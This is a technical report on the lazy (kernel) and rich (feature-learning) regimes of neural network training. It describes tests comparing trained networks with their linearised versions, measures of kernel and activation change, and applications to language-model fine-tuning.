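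Göring and colleagues repaired the theory by giving each input its own adjustable limit on the size of its weights. If the weights on an input grow, the limit loosens and they can grow further. The new theory closely predicted the error on new inputs across a range of dataset sizes and noise levels. It still treats the neurons as independent, so it reproduces the selection of inputs without modelling the interactions that cause it. It describes the network only after training has settled, and it may work better for targets with a few relevant inputs.

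Whether the number of specialised neurons grows with width is a separate question. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate it by comparing two costs. A random neuron is very unlikely to point in the one useful direction out of d, so M specialised neurons have a cost of about M × d. If only M of N neurons produce the output, their readout weights must be unusually large, which costs about N/M. The total,

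Md + N/M,

is smallest when M = √(N/d). With N = 10,000 and d = 100, this gives about 10 specialised neurons, and with a million neurons it gives about 100. The number grows, but its share of the layer falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

The number of examples needed is proportional to the total cost, which is about 2,000 for the smaller network. With fixed features, the cost for a cubic target is about d³, or a million. These estimates ignore constant factors, but the gap shows why a trained network would end up with specialised neurons.

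Rubin and colleagues counted specialised neurons in networks with an S-shaped activation function and a cubic target, and the number did rise in proportion to √(N/d). For ReLU networks learning a parity, they predict that the number stays finite as width grows. In networks with two hidden layers, widening the first layer eventually shifted specialisation on the basic linear feature from the first layer to the second. So neither the fraction of neurons that specialise nor the layer they are in is the same in every network.

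The method is heuristic. Like the theory by Göring and colleagues, it applies to networks trained to equilibrium, and it does not show when during training the neurons specialise.

### Smooth curves made of abrupt steps

Sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve, as they did in the language model that learned to add. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resulting curve can follow a power law, as the loss curves of many large models do. The target function is a sum of many neurons pointing in perpendicular directions, and the readout strength of the p-th neuron falls as p^(−β). The network being trained has slightly more neurons than it needs, starts from tiny weights and sees a new random input at every step.

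Each target neuron is learned in a sharp transition. Until shortly before the transition, the network neuron that will match the target has almost no overlap with it and almost zero length. Its direction and length then reach nearly their final values within a short interval. Network neurons that end up without a target stay close to zero throughout. The p-th transition comes at a time proportional to p^β, so weaker target neurons are learned later.

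When β = 1 and time is measured so that the p-th neuron appears at time p, the p-th target neuron adds 1/p² to the loss, up to a constant factor, until the network learns it. The loss remaining after time t is then the sum of 1/p² over all p greater than t, which is about 1/t. The first transition removes about 61 per cent of the initial loss, while the hundredth removes about 1 per cent of what is left, too little to see on an ordinary plot. For other values of β above one half, the same argument gives a loss proportional to t^((1−2β)/β), the power law that Ren and colleagues prove, which holds until the network runs out of neurons.

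A lazy network can produce the same curve. Suppose its p-th mode also adds 1/p² to the initial loss, but the error in that mode decays from the start at a rate of 1/p. The remaining loss is then the sum over p of (1/p²) exp(−2t/p), which is about 1/(2t) for large t. In both networks the loss halves whenever the training time doubles, but in the first, one neuron at a time jumps from almost nothing to its final size, while in the lazy network all the modes change gradually together. So a smooth loss curve is not evidence that many small changes happened at the same time.

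The proof by Ren and colleagues relies on bell-curve inputs, perpendicular target directions and an activation function that makes each direction slow to find. Real data satisfy none of these conditions exactly, but the steps do seem to blend there too. In slides on alternating gradient flows, Kunin (2025) shows a two-layer ReLU network trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its loss did not fall in visible steps, even when training started from very small weights. Kunin suggests that successive steps overlap and that many small ones add up to a smooth decline. The loss curve cannot confirm this, because a lazy network's curve would also be smooth.

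Steps in the loss also do not prove that only a few parts changed. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, although its frequency alone would suggest ten times as long.

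They reproduced the delay in a model that has no neurons and no products of weights. Each skill is a fixed direction in a space of 1,000 weights, and the skill level is the distance moved along that direction. Under plain gradient descent, both skills improve from the start, each at a rate proportional to its frequency. Under sign descent, the simplest version of Adam, the common skill determines which way nearly every weight moves until that skill's gradient has almost vanished. The rare skill then starts to improve. Ordinary Adam's behavior was between these two. With many skills, the learning curves after the first few were smoother, especially when the frequencies were less unequal.

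In this model, learning the first skill under sign descent moves each of the 1,000 weights by only about 0.04. The contributions of these changes all have the same sign and add up to the whole skill. The skills appear one after another, even though each is the sum of a thousand small changes. To find out whether a few parts account for most of the change in function, one has to track the parts and count how many the learned function depends on.

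## Testing the account on a trained network

To find out how a particular network learned, we need its weights from before and after training, a record of the run that lets us repeat it, and some held-out inputs (ones it did not train on). The table shows what the explanations so far predict for four tests.

| Test | Many small changes to fixed features | Many small contributions from changed features | A few dominant parts |
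|---|---|---|---|
| Train the linearised network on the same data | Outputs match to the end | Outputs drift apart | Outputs drift apart |
| Compare the tangent kernel and activations before and after | Both almost unchanged | Both change by an order-one amount | Kernel changes, most activations may not |
| Raise the output scale α and train again | Same learned function | Different function | Different function |
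| Count the parts that carry the change | Proportional to width | Proportional to width | Few, or a shrinking share of the layer |

### Training the linearised network beside the real one

We give the linearised network the same starting weights, batches and learning rate as the real one, train both for the same number of steps, and compare their outputs on the held-out inputs. We can measure the error by dividing the average squared gap between the two outputs by the average squared change in the real network's output during training. If the real outputs change by about 1 and the gap is about 0.1, the error is about 1 per cent.

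Accuracy is a weaker basis for comparison, because two networks can classify the same number of images correctly but differ on which ones. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reports that linearisation changes the point in training at which a network learns easy and difficult examples, a difference that an average can hide. The comparison has to run to the end of training, since any smooth model stays close to its linearised version early in training.

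In an early comparison, Chizat and colleagues made two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, seven or eight times wider and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They multiplied each network's output by α, so α = 1 is the usual setting. At α = 10⁷, every ReLU was active for the same inputs after training as before, so the network was effectively its linearised version.

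| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The standard networks clearly learned differently from their linearised versions. But the linearised networks failed even on their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to some modes learning extremely slowly. The gap of about 30 points therefore reflects both slow training and the lack of feature learning, so it doesn't show how well the fixed features could have done. Other linear methods, with random or hand-designed features, reached 82 to 84 per cent on the same task.

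We can avoid slow training by calculating the linearised network's exact fit from the tangent kernel. This is difficult because the kernel table for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries, even with a single output.

Because of these computing demands, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used only 64 CIFAR-10 images in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. They trained WideResNets, a type of image network, using gradient descent and tangent-kernel scaling. The training and test losses closely followed those of the linearised network. When they randomly replaced some of the labels during training, the loss curves of the trained and linearised networks separated, and the first layer's weights shrank. The same architecture can therefore be lazy or rich depending on the training method.

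Their explanation uses the quantity that stays constant in linear networks, the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's two sets of weights. It is constant only if the steps are infinitely small. For a linear neuron with readout weight a and hidden weights w, one step at learning rate η changes |w|² − a² by

η² r² (a² |x|² − (w·x)²),

where r is the remaining error. Under tangent-kernel scaling a is small in a very wide network, so the bracket is usually negative and the hidden weights shrink. With correct labels, r goes to zero and the shrinking stops. Label noise of size σ keeps r² at about σ² or more, so the squared length keeps falling by about η²σ² per step. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, this is only 0.000025, but 40,000 such steps add up to a change of 1. Here the coherent sum runs over training steps instead of neurons.

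Zhang and colleagues prove this for two-layer linear networks with a very small learning rate. They saw the same separation from the linearised network when they trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights. In another experiment, label noise raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 percentage points. That experiment had no linearised network for comparison, so it does not show that leaving the lazy regime caused the gain. The close match without noise may also not hold on larger datasets, because the linear approximation tends to get worse as the number of examples grows.

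### Measuring how far the kernel and activations moved

For the second test, we calculate the tangent kernel for every pair of held-out inputs before and after training, which gives two tables of values. The relative change is the size of the difference between the tables divided by the size of the first table. We define the size of a table as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a lazy network, the relative change is close to zero.

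Many studies instead report the cosine similarity between the two tables, which ignores their overall size. If every entry doubles, the relative change is 1, but the cosine is also 1, its maximum. The network then learns twice as fast but learns the same modes in the same order. Both numbers are worth calculating, because together they distinguish growth from a change of shape.

The cosine can stay high even when what the network learns changes a lot. In the digit experiment by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel's largest eigenvalue was about 42 times the second. If the second became five times larger, so that the network learned that mode five times as fast, the cosine calculated from the three largest modes would still be above 0.99, because the first mode, which was nearly the same for every image, dominates the calculation. Subtracting the average from the kernel before comparing, or comparing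 the modes one by one, reduces the problem.

To measure how the activations change, we record each neuron's response to the same inputs before and after training. We look at the whole distribution of changes because an average over 10,000 neurons can hide ten that changed completely. Chizat and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of ReLU neurons that are active for the same inputs after training as before. It misses any change that doesn't switch a neuron on or off, such as a doubling of its activation. The size of the weight changes can't replace either measurement, because activations can change by 100 per cent while hidden weights change by one per cent.

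A large change in the kernel may not have affected the outputs we care about. To check, we can fit the training data with the initial kernel and then with the final one, and compare both fits with the trained network on held-out inputs. If the initial kernel does as well as the network, the feature changes were unnecessary, but if only the final kernel does, they account for the improvement. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that the final kernel gave essentially the same error as the trained network. A good fit with the final kernel is not evidence of lazy training, because training has already adapted that kernel to the labels.

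### Repeating the run at other output scales and widths

A network that is already lazy should learn almost the same function when we multiply α by ten, subtract the starting output and adjust the learning rate. Chizat and colleagues tested this on an ordinary VGG-11, raising α from 1 to 10⁷ in factors of ten. As α grew, more neurons stayed active for the same inputs during training, and test accuracy dropped sharply before levelling off, as expected in the lazy regime. The standard network, at α = 1, was therefore far from lazy.

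Geiger and colleagues varied scale and width together. In their main experiment, they trained networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 images of clothes into two groups. They varied the output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude and trained 10 to 20 networks at each setting. Multiplying their output multiplier by √N gives the α used in this report.

When they plotted the change in the kernel against this α, the curves for different widths coincided. For α well above 1, the relative change fell as 1/α, the same rate as the relative change in each neuron's contribution. Near α = 1, the change was about as large as the initial kernel, and as α decreased further, the change grew roughly as α^(−1.3). These results are for a smooth activation function. With ReLUs, there was also an intermediate range in which the change fell only as one over the square root of the multiplier.

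We can check whether a network's laziness comes from its output scale by widening the network. If we keep α fixed, the kernel should change about as much as before, but under the usual convention, in which α grows like √N, it should change less. Chizat and colleagues saw the effect on test error in a task with 100-dimensional inputs, where wider networks generalised poorly under the √N convention but the error stayed near zero with α = 1.

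Better performance at larger width is not evidence for either regime. Geiger and colleagues found that, in both regimes, the variance between networks with different random starts fell as 1/N. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the error of the averaged output hardly depended on width. Wider networks therefore did better mainly because their outputs depended less on the random start.

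The same randomness can look like feature learning if we compare a network with the infinite-width kernel. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) asked how many training examples it takes before finite width matters. They trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials, mostly at width 1,000, with 20 random starts on each of 20 random datasets for every setting. Finite width became important at about √N examples, where N is the width. For N = 1,000, this is about 32 examples, up to a constant factor.

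They explain this by comparing two errors. For these polynomials, the infinite-width kernel's error falls as the inverse square of the number of examples. The error from the random initialization stays at about 1/N as examples are added. The two errors are equal at about √N examples, and beyond that more data hardly helps a lazy network.

Feature learning delayed this point. Rich networks did better than the infinite-width kernel for a middle range of dataset sizes, but with enough data the random start limited them too. A difference from the infinite-width prediction, in either direction, therefore doesn't by itself show which regime a network is in. The linearised version of the same network is a better comparison because it has the same random start. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues also found that averaging 20 lazy networks brought them close to the infinite-width result, so averaging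 is another way to separate chance differences from feature learning.

### Counting the parts that carry the change

Suppose the change in a neuron's contribution at one held-out input is c. The effective number of parts is

(Σc)² / Σc²,

where both sums run over the last hidden layer. If 10,000 neurons each change by 0.0001, this is 1²/0.0001 = 10,000. If ten neurons change by 0.1 and the rest don't change, it is 1²/0.1 = 10, and for a single neuron it is 1. We calculate it at many inputs, because different neurons may be responsible at different ones.

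The ratio also depends on the signs of the changes. If the 10,000 changes have random signs, (Σc)² is about equal to Σc² on average, and the ratio is around 1, as it would be for a single neuron. Replacing each c by its absolute value in the first sum brings the ratio back to 10,000. A low signed ratio with a high unsigned one therefore means that many parts changed but their changes largely cancelled.

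The ratio will not reach N even in a perfectly lazy network. If the neurons are ReLUs with normally distributed inputs centred on zero, and only the readout weights are trained, on one example, the ratio is about N/6, or 1,670 for 10,000 neurons. This is because each change is proportional to the squared activation, which is zero for half of the neurons and varies among the rest. If all changes are the same size but 55 per cent are positive and 45 per cent negative, the ratio is only N/100. Measuring the ratio at several widths makes it easier to interpret. It should grow in proportion to N if the whole layer takes part, and more slowly if a few neurons dominate. In one of the networks Rubin and colleagues studied, for example, it grows like √N.

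The ratio can also mislead when a few large contributions are mixed with many small ones. Suppose ten neurons supply half of the change and 9,990 supply the other half. The ratio is about 40, so we might wrongly conclude that almost all of the layer was irrelevant. To check, we can restore the ten largest contributions to their values before training and measure how much of the learned change remains, which in this example would be half.

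The count does not show whether the features were fixed or how many different ones there were. A layer of near-copies of 50 useful neurons can have as high a count as a layer of random features. The count also does not show which layer's weights produced the change.

### Whether feature change improves generalisation

Once we know that the features changed, we still need to know whether the change helped. Early experiments gave mixed results. Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training made image networks perform worse. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime, including on images of handwritten digits, letters, clothes and photographs. Convolutional networks did better in the rich regime on photographs, but neither regime was clearly better on clothes.

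The data mattered as well as the architecture. When Geiger and colleagues reduced the digit images to their ten main directions of variation, the rich regime became slightly better than the lazy regime even for a fully connected network. They had divided the original classes into two groups at random, so the networks may have had less useful structure to discover than in an ordinary task. In later work that they cite, a convolutional network's error on digits fell as one over the cube root of the number of examples in the lazy regime and one over the square root in the rich regime. With a hundred times more data, the error would become about 4.6 times smaller in the lazy regime and ten times smaller in the rich regime, so a comparison at one dataset size can miss much of the rich regime's benefit.

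More recently, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) questioned what the usual measurements mean. Their paper, *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (another version is titled *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*), separates the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. They measure strength by how far the features moved, and quality by the feature learning gap, which is the error of the initial tangent kernel's fit minus the error of the trained network. On staircase functions, the network began to beat the kernel by orders of magnitude at about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well up to about 10,000 examples.

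They then trained networks on shuffled labels, which contain nothing that could help on new inputs. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed similarly with true and shuffled labels. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But when they multiplied the output by 100, this difference disappeared and the error on new inputs hardly changed. Measures based on the last layer's activations also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

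A network may have to change its features greatly to memorise random labels, so a large change in features does not show that the features are good. But the large gap on staircase functions is evidence that learned features can matter a great deal, and the shuffled-label experiments do not show that feature change is useless. For a particular network, the feature learning gap is more informative than the distance its kernel moved, though a fair comparison also needs enough random starts to rule out chance differences.

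Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measure the arrangement of the activations instead. The images in each class produce a cloud of activations in the last layer. The researchers measure how many randomly chosen dimensions are needed to separate the clouds with a flat boundary, whichever classes go on each side. The manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by this number of dimensions, so it is 0.5 if ten classes need 20 dimensions.

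The capacity is approximately (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from zero, and D is the effective number of dimensions they spread into. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4. Two networks can therefore have the same capacity with different radii and dimensions. In networks with one hidden layer, richer training at first reduced both the radius and the dimension, but with very rich training the radius grew while the dimension fell further.

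Capacity can also be used to measure how useful the features were before training. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on simple decision tasks. Networks whose initial weight matrices had low rank started with worse features and changed more during training, but all the networks ended with about the same capacity. If the networks had been compared only by how much they changed, the low-rank ones would have seemed to learn better.

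In the same paper, Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and fitted a new readout to the 100 unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes rose as training became richer, then dropped sharply when it became richer still. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, even corrupted ones, showed no such drop. In the very rich networks, the clouds for the new classes had grown wider. The features had apparently become too specialised for the original ten classes, so whether feature change improves generalisation depends partly on the kind of new input.

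### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning is the main case today where a large, useful network might be lazy. It starts from weights that already work, often uses few examples, and only needs to change the outputs slightly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why a model with 100 million or more weights can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. They extended the tangent kernel to Adam and proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions.

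One condition is a meaningful prompt, which turns the new task into the kind of word prediction the model already does. This agrees with the earlier criterion for lazy training, since a model that starts with a smaller error doesn't have to move as far. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the tasks in that study did not show linear behaviour.

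They tried to make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each selected matrix. The two tasks were CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2, telling positive reviews from negative ones. The table gives part of their results. The last measure of disagreement, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that the real and linearised models assign to the answers.

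| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy of real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| CoLA | 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 80.4% |
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty brought the real and linearised models closer together, but it also lowered accuracy. At the penalties that worked best, the two models still disagreed noticeably. If the KL divergence is an average per example in natural-log units, 0.54 is about the value when one model gives an answer a probability of 96 per cent and the other gives it 50 per cent. Moving farther also did not always increase the disagreement. On SST-2, the model without a penalty moved more than three times as far as the one with λ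 = 0.5, but it disagreed less with its linearised version.

These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Fine-tuning can stay close to the pretrained weights without losing accuracy, but on SST-2 the linearised model did not closely reproduce the network's outputs. The paper's theory covers squared loss and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW. The penalty also limits how far the weights can move more tightly than it limits the output gap, and the proved bound on that gap still grows with training time.

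Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict results before training. They calculated the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue from 32 examples, adding a small constant to both. A large ratio means that some modes learn much more slowly than others. When they fine-tuned the same matrices on four tasks, the ratio ranged from about 10 to 2,320, and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 73.3 per cent as the ratio rose. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. On film reviews alone, the ratio ranged from about 10 to 5,900 depending on which matrices were trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.4 and 89.6 per cent. The ratio may therefore help identify hard tasks, but it did not help choose which weights to train for film reviews.

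*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's tangent kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the initial kernel. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing features, and it uses the initial kernel to select training data. The high similarity is good evidence against a wholesale change in the kernel, but a few large modes can keep the cosine high while smaller ones change, as in the digit example. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites earlier experiments to support the same linear approximation.

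Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, follow the effect of one training example on the model's other answers, step by step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes their formula for a single step as

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η A K(x′, x) G.

G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after the training prompt x. The tangent kernel K determines how the resulting change affects the scores at another prompt x′, and A converts scores into log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* aims to stop models from refusing harmless requests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of prompts, so the paper uses an approximation to save memory. It analyses only the first token of the reply, because the formula describes a single prediction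 and a full reply is a sequence of them.

Ren and Sutherland's formula does not by itself show that fine-tuning is nearly linear, though Simon and colleagues cite their paper as evidence for this. Like Domingos's formula, it uses the current kernel, so it also holds in rich training. To show that fine-tuning is nearly linear, one must also show that the kernel K stays nearly the same from step to step.

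Even when the scores change almost linearly, converting them to probabilities can produce surprising results. Suppose a model gives three replies probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and one gradient step on the scores makes the third less likely. At a learning rate of 1, the step raises the first score by 0.90 and the second by 0.05, and lowers the third by 0.95. The first reply's probability rises to about 0.97, but the second's falls to 0.023 even though its score rose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, can make even the preferred replies less likely if it runs too long. We should therefore look at both scores and probabilities when comparing a language model with its linearised version.

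Reinforcement learning also makes the account harder to test. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the step-by-step analysis to group relative policy optimisation, which trains the model on its own replies, so the training data change at every iteration. A real model and its linearised version would soon be training on different replies. To test the linear approximation separately, we would have to record the real model's replies and rewards and train the linearised model on them.

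None of these results shows that pretraining is lazy. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs long enough that the accumulated updates can replace most of the initial weight matrix. A linearised version would have to predict language using only the random features it started with. Fine-tuning starts with features that pretraining has adapted to language, so it can be lazy and still use learned features. The same four tests apply to pretraining if we linearise the model at its random starting weights. We can also linearise it at later checkpoints and measure how long each approximation stays accurate, which would show whether the features settle before pretraining ends.
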